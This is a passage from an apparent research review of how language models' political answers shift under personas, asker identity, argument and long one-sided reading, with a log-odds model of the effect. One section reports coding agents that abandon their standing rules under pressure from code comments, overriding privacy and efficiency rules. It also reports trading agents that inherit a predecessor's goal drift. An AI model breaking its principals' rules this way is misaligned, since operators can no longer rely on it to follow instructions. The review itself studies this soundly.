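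There were also only six models, so a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval that runs from just below zero to 0.98. And the baselines are too similar for headroom to explain why the models differ. A model that starts at 77% has a tenth more room to move right than one that starts at 70%, yet the largest shift to the right was more than twice the smallest. Some models evidently respond more to an asker's identity than others, regardless of headroom. The two models that moved most, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer.

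### Whether the baseline is already an accommodation

The headroom account assumes that the baseline is the model's position before anything has influenced it. Törnberg and Schimmel question that. They took the 30 most partisan questions and had each model name the answer that "the person asking this question wants to hear" before giving its own. With no information about the asker, the models named the answer Democrats favour 75% of the time and the one Republicans favour 11% of the time. The share naming the Democrats' answer rose only to 87% when the asker was a progressive Democrat, but fell to 19% when the asker was a conservative Republican.

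So the baseline may itself be an accommodation. If a model already treats an unnamed asker much as it treats a progressive one, then announcing a progressive asker adds little information, and the answers would barely move even on a scale with unlimited room to the left. Announcing a conservative asker would tell the model more, so the answers would shift further. This produces the same imbalance as headroom does, but for a different reason.

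In a separate probe, the models usually described the unnamed asker as a researcher, pollster or academic, often giving the multiple-choice format as the reason. But when the models rated that person's politics from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, very close to the midpoint. Törnberg and Schimmel read this as support for their account, but the support seems weaker than they suggest, because a model may also name the Democratic answer as the one the asker wants if it treats that answer as correct and predicts that people want correct answers.

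Their test of other askers supports the same conclusion. On the same 30 questions, an ordinary American or a retiree as the asker moved the models' answers away from the Democrats by about 0.03, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. A student doing civics homework made almost no difference. The shifts for these askers should have been noticeably larger if the left-leaning baseline were mostly politeness toward an imagined academic. The models may accommodate the asker they imagine, but most of the baseline remains when the asker changes, as long as the new one doesn't announce a party.

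The idea could still matter for long reading. Giving a model 80,000 words of conservative thought suggests something about the user, and the model might respond to the person it infers as well as to the text. No one has separated these two effects in the reading experiment.

### Shifts in the wrong direction

Too little room can reduce a shift to nothing, but it can't reverse it. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) reported reversals in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*. They had seven open models take the Political Compass Test while playing each of 200,000 invented people, such as a local historian or a farmer. Then they repeated the test with the words "left leaning libertarian" or "right leaning authoritarian" added to every description. The figures below are average shifts on the economic axis, which runs from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

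| Model | After the left-libertarian label | After the right-authoritarian label |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.68 | +1.42 |
| Zephyr-7B | +1.12 | +1.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.83 | +1.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.74 | +4.52 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.02 | +4.67 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.90 | +5.20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −1.77 | +5.55 |

The three large models fit the headroom account, with small moves left and large moves right. Three of the four small models moved right under both labels, and Qwen2.5-7B moved further right when told it was left-leaning than when told it was right-leaning. One possible cause is the word "libertarian", which usually suggests free markets in American usage. A small model might respond to that word more than to "left leaning". All seven models moved toward the libertarian end of the social axis, as this explanation requires.

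The reversal is fragile, though. *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the same team of the same four small models, reported that under the left-libertarian label Mistral moved 2.18 points left and Zephyr 1.99. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B barely moved. Between the two papers, the economic shift changed direction for all four models. The later study cleaned up the descriptions and forced the models to choose one of the four permitted answers, and details like these may have been enough to change the direction.

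Debevc and colleagues gave three small models a left-libertarian persona, which raised the share of left-wing economic answers by one percentage point in each, although each had room for a rise of more than 40 points. A right-libertarian persona moved the same models 9, 11 and 24 points to the right. The models had only slightly more room on that side, so headroom can't account for the difference.

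Larger models can also move less than their starting position allows, depending on what else a persona contains. With no persona, the largest Gemma 3 model gave the authoritarian answer to 30% of the social statements. An authoritarian-right persona raised this to 81%, but an authoritarian-left persona raised it only to 53%, even though the starting point and direction were the same. In one answer as an authoritarian leftist, the model disagreed with "an eye for an eye" because it preferred to rehabilitate offenders and address the conditions that lead to crime. Debevc and colleagues describe this persona as failing to move most models in the authoritarian direction, but their measure records which side of the axis the answers end up on. Compared with their own baselines, all the models except the smallest did move toward authority, though not very far. Bućan and colleagues found something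 similar when they asked for unusual combinations. All seven of their models came closer to left-progressive and right-traditional positions than to left-traditional and right-progressive ones.

### Headroom and the shape of the exposure curve

All of these experiments used instructions, labels or a sentence about the asker. Unlike a persona, a book doesn't tell a model how to answer, so the fractions of headroom used in these experiments are a poor guide to how far a book would move a model. But the model's starting position still limits how far long reading can move it in a given direction.

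Suppose each further stretch of text converts the same fraction, q, of the answers that still oppose it. After n stretches the drift is

D(n) = H × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

where H is the headroom at the start. H sets the height of the curve and has no effect on its shape. With four times the headroom, the drift is four times as large at every length, but both curves reach half their final height after the same amount of reading.

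In the invented rent-control example, the book against rent control moved the model 6, 17 and 32 points at the three lengths, out of a possible 80. If the book in favour had moved the model by the same fractions of the 20 points available to it, the shifts would have been 1.5, 4.3 and 8 points. Instead, it moved the model 8 points at every length. Headroom can explain why the shift never exceeded 8 points, but not why it had already reached 8 at the shortest length.

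Small curves are harder to interpret than large ones, which supports the headroom account a little. With 51 questions, shifts of 1.5, 4.3 and 8 points amount to roughly one, two and four answers, so random variation could easily make such a curve look flat. However, to explain the results, random variation would have to produce an early rise followed by a stop in several models.

The account could also hold if room to move included only the answers that were open to change. About 11 of GPT-5's 51 baseline answers were conservative. Some may have concerned nuclear power or new housing, where a progressive book needn't argue for the other answer. If only two or three of the 11 were open to change, and those changed easily, the progressive curve would rise early and then level off, with most of the conservative answers still in place. The conservative curve could keep climbing if the many progressive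 answers ranged from easy to hard to change. But the shapes of the curves would then depend on how firmly the model held each answer, which can't be inferred from the share of conservative answers at baseline.

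## How evidence adds up in the context, and when it stops

How far an answer moves depends partly on how strongly the model favored it at the start. Percentages are a poor measure of this, because it takes far more evidence to get from 98% to 99% than from 50% to 51%. A better measure is log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the answer. An even split has log-odds of 0, 80% is 1.39, 95% is 2.94 and 99% is 4.60, and the scale has no upper or lower limit. The rise from 80% to 88% in the rent-control example adds 0.61 to the log-odds, which is more than the 0.49 added by a rise from 50% to 62%.

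Independent pieces of evidence add up on the log-odds scale. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. Evidence that doubles the odds always adds 0.69 to the log-odds, but it raises a probability of 50% by about 17 points and one of 95% by only about 2.

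### A formula for the exposure curve

Many researchers treat in-context learning as updating of this kind. During pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many sorts of writer, and each new passage in the context is evidence about which sort wrote the current text. After a long conservative book, a conservative answer is a more probable continuation. On this view, the model's answers could change because a conservative writer has become more likely, even if the model never weighed the book's arguments.

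Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this idea into a formula. Let c be a concept, such as a particular persona, and let c′ be everything else. After a context x, Bayes' rule gives

log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The first term on the right is the baseline, a constant b equal to the log-odds of the concept before the model has any context. The second term is the evidence in the context.

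To work out the second term, Bigelow and colleagues assume that a concept loses support in proportion to the number of examples that contradict it. Their contexts contained N answered questions, and every answer fitted c. Each example therefore reduces support for c′ by the same amount and leaves support for c unchanged. If nothing else mattered, the evidence would grow in proportion to N, so 100 examples would count for ten times as much as 10.

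Real models learn less from later examples. Earlier studies had found that a model's error in predicting the nth example shrinks roughly as A/n^α, where A and α are constants. The sum of these errors from the first example to the Nth is about A·N^(1−α)/(1 − α). Dividing the sum by N gives a discount, and applying that discount to the straight line leaves evidence of γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1 − α). The full formula is

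log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

γ is the strength of the evidence, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, is how quickly further examples come to add less evidence. At α = 0 the evidence grows linearly, and near α = 1 it almost stops growing. The last term represents steering, in which researchers add a vector to the model's internal activations at a strength m. Steering at a given strength raises or lowers the log-odds by the same amount at every context length. Without steering, m = 0 and the last term is zero.

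Converting the log-odds to a probability, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)), gives an S-shaped curve. If the concept's initial probability is below 0.5, so that b is negative, the probability reaches 0.5 at N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on traits that models seldom show: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two forms of nihilism. For each trait, they asked the model whether it would say each of 1,000 statements. They put between 0 and 128 answered questions in the context, averaged the results over 100 random sequences, and repeated this at many steering strengths. On data left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions for Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Results were similar for two other small models and the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

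This is an impressive fit for four adjustable numbers, but the test doesn't show that the formula can predict what happens in a longer context. The researchers held out steering strengths, not context lengths, so the formula was fitted using data from every length. They also chose traits on which they expected models to reach nearly 100% within 128 examples, so a plateau well below 100% had little chance of appearing.

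The study also included a smaller test on traits that models show more readily, such as an interest in science, which is the closest it came to testing congruent reading. The correlation fell to 0.87, and some of the curves rose more steeply or levelled off earlier. This is at least the kind of difference that would be expected if the direction of content matters.

In these experiments, N counts questions with explicit answers, all pointing the same way. A book has few questions or explicit answers, and much of it may be neutral, so using the number of tokens in place of the number of examples is a guess.

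### Equal evidence, unequal curves

With that guess, the formula can produce both curves from the reading experiment. In an example with invented numbers, a model initially gives 80% progressive answers, so its log-odds start at 1.39. If N is measured in thousands of tokens and γ and α are both 0.5, the evidence is half the square root of N. Progressive reading adds this amount to the log-odds, and conservative reading subtracts it.

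| Exposure | Evidence | Progressive answers after progressive reading | Progressive answers after conservative reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 5,000 tokens | 1.12 | 92.4% (up 12.4 points) | 56.7% (down 23.3 points) |
| 20,000 tokens | 2.24 | 97.4% (up 17.4 points) | 29.9% (down 50.1 points) |
| 80,000 tokens | 4.47 | 99.7% (up 19.7 points) | 4.4% (down 75.6 points) |

The two books are equally strong at every length, but the curve for progressive reading flattens early while the curve for conservative reading keeps rising. By 5,000 tokens, progressive reading has used 62% of its headroom and conservative reading 29%. Under the constant-fraction rule these percentages would be equal, but on the log-odds scale the baseline affects the curve's shape as well as its height. Conservative reading moves the model through the middle of the scale, where a given amount of evidence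 changes the percentage most. The model reaches an even split after about 7,700 tokens and still has plenty of room to move after that.

The conservative curve is also close to a straight line when plotted the way Geng and colleagues plotted theirs. Its three steps add 23, 27 and 26 points.

### The same formula with realistic shifts

The shifts in this example are far larger than the real ones. Most of the net shifts that Geng and colleagues found after models read the texts were below ten points. Grok 4 was the main exception. It moved 15.2 points left after progressive texts and only 2.2 points right after conservative ones, the reverse of the usual pattern.

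Smaller shifts make a serious difference to the argument. GPT-5 began with 21.6% conservative answers and moved 7.2 points right after conservative texts. Suppose that shift took 80,000 tokens, keep α at 0.5, and give the progressive books equal strength. The formula then predicts this:

| Exposure | Shift right after conservative reading | Shift left after progressive reading |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens | 1.7 points | 1.6 points |
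| 20,000 tokens | 3.4 points | 3.1 points |
| 80,000 tokens | 7.2 points | 5.8 points |

Both curves keep rising. They are nearly the same because a small amount of evidence E moves an answer by about p(1 − p)E, and p(1 − p) has the same value whichever way the evidence points. They separate only after the answer has moved a long way. GPT-5's actual shift after progressive texts was 1.4 points, not 5.8.

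A questionnaire has many questions, though, and GPT-5 may give the same answer to most of them almost every time. Suppose its usual answer is progressive on 40 questions and conservative on 11, and it gives each usual answer 98% of the time. Evidence of 1.5 on the log-odds scale now moves the average 5.3 points right after a conservative book and 2.6 points left after a progressive one. This brings back the lopsided result but not the early stop. If evidence again grows with the square root of length, the progressive shift doubles with each fourfold increase in length, from 0.7 points at 5,000 tokens to 1.3 at 20,000 and 2.6 at 80,000.

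So equal evidence can explain why conservative reading moves a model further, but it can explain an early stop only if the model's answers are already near the end of the scale. GPT-5 still gave most of its conservative answers.

The formula can still fit an early stop if α differs between books. Going from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens quadruples the evidence at α = 0.5 but adds only 32% at α = 0.9. A policy manual and a work of theory could differ this much in α, in which case the early stop would be due to other differences between the books rather than their direction.

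Another option is to add a ceiling. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) applied the same formula to models that infer the structure of a network from examples in their context, with separate parameters for accuracy before and after the transition. This lets the curve level off at any accuracy, but it doesn't explain why the plateau is at that level.

### Whether models keep count of their evidence

There is good evidence that models accumulate some kinds of evidence over many steps. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a biological hypothesis, such as that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene, followed by up to 16 real experimental results. After each result, the model stated the probability that the hypothesis was true, and the researchers recorded the change in log-odds. Every model tested,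 including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, grew more confident in the correct answer as the results came in. But the updates were larger than the results justified, and they depended on the order of the results, which shouldn't matter when the evidence is the same.

Ideal updating also rules out foreseeable trends in a reasoner's predictions. The average of its possible next predictions, weighted by probability, should equal its present prediction, which mathematicians call the martingale property. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) found violations of this property, and uncertainty that did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. That conclusion doesn't necessarily rule out the log-odds formula, which Bigelow and colleagues fitted to averages over many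 contexts and which they say describes averages better than individual cases. But it does mean that a good fit doesn't prove the model is updating by Bayes' rule.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used coin tosses in *Same Answer, Different Future* because the right answer is known exactly. They gave nine open models either a record of 64 tosses or a summary stating how many were heads. They then added 16 new tosses and measured how far each model's estimate moved, which shows how much weight it gave the earlier evidence. For an ideal observer, the record and the summary each count as 64 tosses. Across the nine models, the record counted as between 20 and 53 tosses and the summary as between 9 and 151, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When Llama-3.1-8B predicted the next toss, a record of 64 counted as only 17, and the record's weight hardly grew after the first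 32 tosses.

Li and colleagues argue that models keep no running count of evidence and instead work out its weight each time from the text they re-read. When a model reasoned first and wrote the counts into its context, 64 tosses counted as 58 to 67 in either form. In the reading experiment, each model had summarised the book before it answered, so the summary could have carried more or less weight than the book's 80,000 words. Coin tosses are very different from political theory, but if the form of the text changes the weight of a single toss this much, N is a doubtful measure of how much evidence a book contains.

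### The same shift after 5 judgments as after 50

The strongest evidence against gradual accumulation comes from *AMEL*, for which Temkit Sid-Ali collected 84,088 answers from 12 models judging whether code was ready for use, comments were appropriate and meals were healthy. Earlier judgments in the conversation shifted the verdicts by about 5 percentage points on average, and the size of the shift had practically no correlation with the length of the history. Five one-sided judgments had the same effect at the start of a 50-turn conversation as they did at the end or spread throughout.

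Under the log-odds formula with α = 0.5, 50 judgments should carry about three times as much evidence as 5. Sid-Ali concludes that gradual Bayesian updating doesn't fit the results, and that the models detect a pattern quickly and then gain nothing from seeing more of it.

The flat curve supports the case less than it appears to, because the earlier judgments were correct. They rejected bad code and approved good code, as any competent reviewer would, so they carried little information about how strict the reviewer was and none about the next item. More judgments like these would add little evidence however long the context, which leaves unexplained why the models shifted at all. Political books are different because they argue for positions on some of the questions.

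The plateau also doesn't hold everywhere. In a follow-up that measured the probability of the answer's first word, Llama 3.2 3B moved further after 50 turns than after 5, by 13 points with mostly positive histories and 4 with mostly negative ones. The study also has no data for fewer than five turns, though models can change considerably that early. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) put models through five turns of mounting scepticism about climate science. A single sceptical message had no effect on a Mistral model, but by the fifth there was an effect. A Llama model asserted established facts less and less firmly but corrected myths more and more firmly. Because the scepticism grew stronger with each turn, length alone can't explain the later drift.

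Sid-Ali also compared the same items under both histories and found that mostly negative histories produced shifts 1.52 times as large as mostly positive ones. This negativity asymmetry could come from a preference for the word "no" or from the idea of rejection. To separate the two, Sid-Ali reversed the question for two models, asking whether code should be rejected, but with only 21 items the differences weren't significant.

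Balanced histories, which should have pulled neither way, shifted the answers by 10.1 points, almost as much as the 11.3 points for mostly negative histories. *AMEL* describes this as a push toward "no" and suggests that any run of earlier judgments may make a model more critical. But the paper defines the score after negative and balanced histories as the change in the share of "no" answers, and both scores are negative, which implies that "no" became less common. This is consistent with the follow-up on first-word probabilities, where both positive and negative histories raised GPT-4.1 Nano's probability of "yes" from its starting value of 13%.

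If the formula is right, all three kinds of history pushed models toward "yes". The ratio of 1.52 then compares only the sizes of the shifts and doesn't show that negative histories pulled models toward negative verdicts. The flat curve would then mostly reflect the models having made earlier judgments, whatever those judgments were. Length alone doesn't explain the whole effect, since 50 turns of plain factual questions had a much smaller effect than 50 balanced judgments in the two models Sid-Ali checked.

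Whichever way the answers moved, items on which a model was unsure at baseline shifted more than twice as much as items on which it always gave the same answer (0.36 against 0.15 standard deviations, or 13.5 points against 4.1). This fits the log-odds formula well, because p(1 − p) is largest near an even split. A model may therefore combine a log-odds response with an input that stops growing after a few turns.

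A negativity asymmetry could make one side's books more effective if they spent more of their pages rejecting things, but no one has measured this for the books in the reading experiment. The asymmetry would make the shift larger but wouldn't keep it growing for longer, because in Sid-Ali's main experiment the shift was flat after both negative and positive histories.

### Drift that settles at a level

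A different explanation for a plateau is that something pulls the model back. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, describe drift as a quantity D that changes from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

Here g is the systematic tendency to drift or recover, η is random variation, and δ is the effect of any correction, such as reminding the model of its task. If g becomes negative when D is large, it acts as a restoring force, and D settles where the push away and the pull back balance.

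To estimate that level, they plotted the change in D at each turn against its current value and fitted a straight line, ΔD = a + bD. (This a and b are unrelated to those in the log-odds formula.) A negative slope b means that high values tend to fall. The change is zero on average when a + bD = 0, so the equilibrium is D* = −a/b. For Llama-3.1-70B, the fit gave a = 15.5 and b = −1.05, so D* is about 14.8.

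D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tested model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which served as a stand-in for behaviour that sticks to the goal. It measures how far apart the two distributions are, not a change of opinion. In one task, the tested model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for a more conversational tone and personal anecdotes. In the other, it played a customer with a fixed aim, such as exchanging a keyboard. Because the two models are different, D will be above zero from the first turn, before any drift. GPT-4.1 was also given the same conversation, so a change that affected both models equally wouldn't show up in D.

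Divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band in both tasks. Reminders of the goal lowered divergence by 6% to 12% in the customer task. In the rewriting task, they lowered the estimated equilibrium from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 1.8 to 0.6 for GPT-4.1, but it rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama-3.1-70B. Reminders usually help, but less reliably than the paper's abstract suggests.

The evidence for a restoring force is weaker. If D only varied at random around a fixed average, an unusually high value would usually be followed by a lower one, because most values are lower. The fitted slope would then be about −1, and −a/b would be the average. Three of the six slopes that Dongre and colleagues report are within 0.05 of −1. Another is −2.44, which would make the equilibrium unstable, because each deviation would be followed by one in the opposite direction and 1.44 times as large.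 With only eight turns per conversation, that figure is probably noise. The results count against runaway drift in these tasks, but they don't distinguish a pull back toward equilibrium from random variation around a fixed average.

The closest evidence on opinions comes from *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), in which models discussed a topic and rated their own stance from 1 to 5 after every turn. When two copies of the same model talked without assigned sides, their stance settled at a level that differed from model to model. Conversations between different models followed no single pattern, and some models kept an assigned side throughout. It is therefore plausible that a model's opinions settle at some level, at least in conversation. A book pushes more steadily in one direction, and nobody has shown where a model's opinions settle as it reads one.

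### Where each account puts the plateau

The three accounts make different predictions about a long one-sided text.

| Account | Where drift levels off | What direction changes |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence adds up in log-odds | At the end of the scale | Congruent reading gets there sooner and moves the answers less |
| The model detects a pattern early | After a few turns or pages, with room left | Possibly the size of the shift, but not when it stops |
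| A pull balances the push | At any level, depending on the strength of each | Nothing, unless the pull is stronger on one side |

None of these explanations fits the reading experiment without changes. Adding up evidence explains why the conservative curves keep rising, but not why the progressive curves flatten while a fifth of GPT-5's answers are still conservative, unless the progressive books ran out of relevant evidence. Early detection explains why the progressive curves flatten, but if it were right, the conservative curves should have flattened too.

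A push from the text and a pull back toward the model's original answers can together produce both the early plateau and the long climb, but only if the pull is stronger in one direction. If each stretch of text pushes the answers by u and the pull removes a fraction k of the drift so far, the drift levels off at u/k. A larger k makes it level off sooner and at a lower value. To match the experiment, k would have to be larger after progressive reading, so the pull on a left-leaning model would have to be stronger when it drifts further left than when it drifts right.

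## When models move further toward what they already favour

When models judge arguments or follow rules, they often move more readily toward what they already favour. Limited headroom would produce the opposite pattern, because a model has less room to move toward a side it already takes. The finding also doesn't fit with something pulling left-leaning models back whenever they drift further left, which would soon stop progressive books from having an effect. However, the experiments behind this finding measured quite different things, and some didn't measure drift at all.

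### Arguments for progressive and conservative positions

In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) studied how four open models from the Qwen and Llama families respond when a user argues with them about politics. Each model first answered a political proposition on its own, as a baseline, then discussed it with the user for up to five turns. After every turn, a panel of language models judged whether the reply challenged, qualified, accepted or amplified the user's argument. Accepting and amplifying both counted as adoption.

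Some of the arguments came from Debate.org, a website for multi-round debates. The researchers reconstructed 5,376 of these debates with a model in place of one debater. By the fifth turn, the models adopted 39.0% of arguments from left-leaning debaters, 15.5% from right-leaning ones and 3.3% from the radical right. But debaters chose their own topics and sides, so these figures don't separate the effect of a debater's politics from the effect of the position defended. Also, few of the debates lasted five turns.

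The researchers also ran nearly 150,000 conversations with simulated users, which let them vary one thing at a time. In the largest set, users with five political orientations, from radical left to radical right, each defended both the progressive and the conservative side of all 62 propositions in the Political Compass Test. The table shows how often the models adopted the users' arguments.

| Position the user defended | First turn | Fifth turn |
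|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 40.3% | 68.4% |
| Conservative | 7.3% | 26.7% |

Much of this gap may reflect positions the models already supported rather than persuasion. Final adoption is a poor measure of drift because a model that already supports a progressive position can adopt an argument for it without changing its view. The gap was already 33 points after one message, and the next four turns widened it to 42. Which side gained more in those four turns depends on the scale. Progressive arguments gained more in percentage points (28 compared with 19), but conservative arguments gained more in log-odds (1.53 compared with 1.17).

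Conversion is a better measure because prior agreement can't inflate it. It counts how often the model ended on the user's side, using only conversations in which the model's baseline answer opposed the user's position. Progressive positions still raised the probability of conversion by 23.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 17.0 to 30.4), after adjustment for the user's politics, expertise and style and for how strongly the model had disagreed.

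Conversion, the fraction of opposing answers that content changes, differed between the two sides. This is a serious problem for the simplest headroom account, which assumed it was the same for both. However, a model can convert more readily to the left and still move further to the right. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are progressive and the rest are conservative. If conservative arguments convert 10% of the progressive answers and progressive arguments convert 33.7% of the conservative ones, the model moves 8 points right but only 6.7 points left, because it started with many more progressive answers.

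The conversion result could also arise without any preference for progressive arguments. A left-leaning model's few conservative answers may be its least firm, and on the log-odds account, answers near an even split change most easily. The adjustment for initial disagreement only distinguished "disagree" from "strongly disagree", so it could easily miss a difference in firmness.

### Different reasons for the same position

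Firmness less easily explains the results when users defended the same position for different reasons. A left-leaning user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-leaning user because it extends state power. Both users take the same side of the same proposition, and Elbouanani and colleagues adjusted for the model's starting answer.

The models still responded more favourably to left-wing reasons. When the user defended a conservative position, the models adopted 37.0% of left-wing arguments by the fifth turn and 10.8% of radical-right ones. When the user defended a progressive position, they adopted 80.1% and 45.9%. The adjusted gap between ordinary left-wing and right-wing users was 13.6 points for adoption and 9.4 points for conversion. This resembles biased assimilation, people's tendency to judge evidence as stronger when it supports what they already believe.

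The paper describes the result as greater receptiveness to left-leaning users, but the arguments contain no reference to the user's politics, so the models were responding to the reasoning. Most of the difference comes from reasoning on the right. Compared with centrist reasoning, left-wing reasoning raised adoption by 5.5 points and radical-left reasoning by 2.6, whereas right-wing reasoning lowered it by 8.2 and radical-right reasoning by 22.0. The radical-right users drew on ethnonationalist and authoritarian ideas, which a safety-trained model might well reject whatever conclusion they supported. Such a rejection can't explain the smaller drop for ordinary conservative reasoning, which relied on ideas like property rights and personal responsibility.

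The gap could still reflect accommodation if models find it easier to go along with some speakers than with others. Elbouanani and colleagues therefore put both original debaters into the same conversation, where a model can't agree with both. The models preferred left-leaning debaters in 61% of comparisons and right-leaning ones in 33%. They agreed with the website's human voters about who won only 57% of the time, so their preferences weren't simply a response to better debating.

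The Political Compass Test is an old questionnaire with unusually abstract statements. On 50 current policy proposals, one of the Qwen models adopted 35.0% of left-wing arguments, 19.2% of right-wing ones and 19.0% of centrist ones. This time the model adopted centrist arguments no more often than right-wing ones, so the order of the groups depends somewhat on the questions.

### Fine-tuning on two encyclopedias

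Elbouanani and colleagues also tested whether new training could remove the preference. They fine-tuned two copies of each of two Qwen models, using identical training settings. One copy learned from political articles on Wikipedia, and the other from articles on the same 52,304 subjects in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model. The table gives the adjusted gap in adoption between left-wing and right-wing users, in percentage points.

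| Model | Before fine-tuning | After Wikipedia | After Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +16.2 | +13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +14.3 | +8.6 | +0.1 |

Grokipedia erased the gap in both models. In the smaller model, the unadjusted adoption rates reversed in favour of radical-right users, but the adjusted gap of −1.2 points is too small to distinguish from zero.

Training on Wikipedia also narrowed the gap, by nearly six points in the larger model, so part of the change after training on Grokipedia may come from training on any encyclopedia. The fair comparison is between the two fine-tuned copies of each model, which differed by 14.4 points for the smaller model and 8.5 for the larger one.

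Fine-tuning changes the weights, so this shift isn't drift. But the shift happened with the same propositions, arguments and scoring, so none of these alone could have forced the original preference for left-wing reasoning. The result doesn't show whether the models still favoured progressive positions after fine-tuning on Grokipedia, because the gap compares users who defended both sides equally often.

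### Rules that oppose security or privacy

Coding agents offer a cleaner test of headroom, because an agent that never breaks its instructions has the same room to start breaking them whichever value the instructions favour. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a standing rule that put one value ahead of another. They used three pairs: utility and privacy, convenience and security, and efficiency and security.

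For each pair, the experiment had a 2 × 2 design. The rule favoured one value or the other, and the code the agent worked on either did or didn't contain comments arguing for the competing value. Saebo and colleagues ran each of the four combinations ten times with each of three models: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. Each run consisted of 12 programming requests in random order, and after each request a program checked whether the new code broke the rule.

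GPT-5 mini gave the most extreme result. When its rule put efficiency ahead of security and the comments argued for security, its violations rose until every run broke the rule at step 9. When the rule and the comments were reversed, it drifted little. In the utility and privacy test, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 often broke a rule against anonymising data when the comments argued for privacy, but almost never broke a rule that required anonymisation. Both also drifted from convenience toward security. However, Haiku 4.5 mostly kept to the efficiency rule, so the pattern didn't hold for every pair, even in the models that generally fit it.

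Grok Code Fast 1 was the exception. It showed little drift toward security, but under pressure it broke the rule that protected privacy and openly told the user that it was leaving the data unanonymised. Saebo and colleagues suggest that it may have had weaker safety training than the other two models.

That explanation is plausible, but the argument for it is circular. The researchers infer which value a model holds more strongly from the direction in which it drifts more, so they can't use the same drift as evidence that strongly held values cause it. An independent measure, such as what each model does with no rule, would show which value was the training default.

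The two kinds of pressure may also have been unequal. Saebo and colleagues ranked the comments by severity, but a warning about security could still be a better reason to depart from a rule than a complaint about speed. A careful human programmer, too, might hesitate to follow a rule that weakens security.

Even so, headroom can't explain the large gaps, because the agents in those tests started with almost no violations under either version of the rule. The convenience and security test did show some violations without any pressure, but these may have been mistakes, since a second check, in which another model looked for deliberate violations, didn't confirm them. A pull toward training defaults fits the gaps better. A rule against anonymising data keeps the agent from doing what it would presumably do without the rule, and the comments give it a reason to return to that behaviour.

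The violations also tended to grow with exposure. The requests came in random order, so later ones weren't systematically harder. But each step added more comments, and the agent's own violations remained in its context, where it could copy them. The same researchers found that kind of copying in a stock-trading simulation, reported in *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026). Newer models told to maximise profit withstood 30 steps of pressure to favour the environment, but several of them drifted after taking over from a weaker model that had already drifted. GPT-5 mini held to its goal in both cases, so its collapse in the coding test reflects something about that rule or those comments and doesn't show that the model gives way to any sustained pressure.

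### Invented statements in answers about the news

A model may also follow its own leanings when it fills gaps in the context. In *Directional Hallucinations*, Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) asked four models a question about each of 21,727 American news articles and told them to answer using only the article. Automated tools picked out sentences that the article didn't support and classified them as left-leaning or right-leaning. When the article leaned right, 63.2% of the classified sentences leaned left.

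The models seem to have been following a leftward default from training rather than pushing back against what they had read. Wang and colleagues report that 67.5% of classified inventions leaned left and that 56–58% matched the side of their article. These numbers imply that about 70% of inventions about left-leaning articles leaned left. The article's politics thus changed the share by only about seven points, in the article's direction. Most of the leftward lean was there whichever kind of article the model had read, as would be expected from a training default.

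The models invented more when they were less certain of the next token, which is also consistent with their falling back on a default where the article gives little guidance. In DeepSeek and Llama, greater uncertainty also made an invented sentence more likely to lean left. Mistral showed no such link, although its invented sentences leaned left about as often as those of the other two models.

The classifier is the weakest part of this evidence. It had to label every sentence left or right, and it scored only 0.74 out of 1 on whole articles. Wang and colleagues point out that random errors would make a real lean look smaller. But they acknowledge that they can't fully rule out the classifier making more errors on one side than the other, which could create a lean where none exists. If it recognised 88% of left-leaning sentences but only 60% of right-leaning ones, an even split would look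 like 64% left. Running it on sentences that the articles did support would show how much of the lean comes from the classifier. Wang and colleagues don't identify where the rest comes from.

### Loaded questions and declared politics

*Framing the Narrative* reported a similar imbalance when it compared loaded questions with ordinary survey questions. Across nine models, wording that favoured one designated side of an issue, usually the progressive one, moved answers 0.74 points toward that side on a five-point scale. Wording that favoured the other side moved them only 0.23 points toward it. The paper calls this asymmetry descriptive and says its design can't show whether the models' baseline positions caused it.

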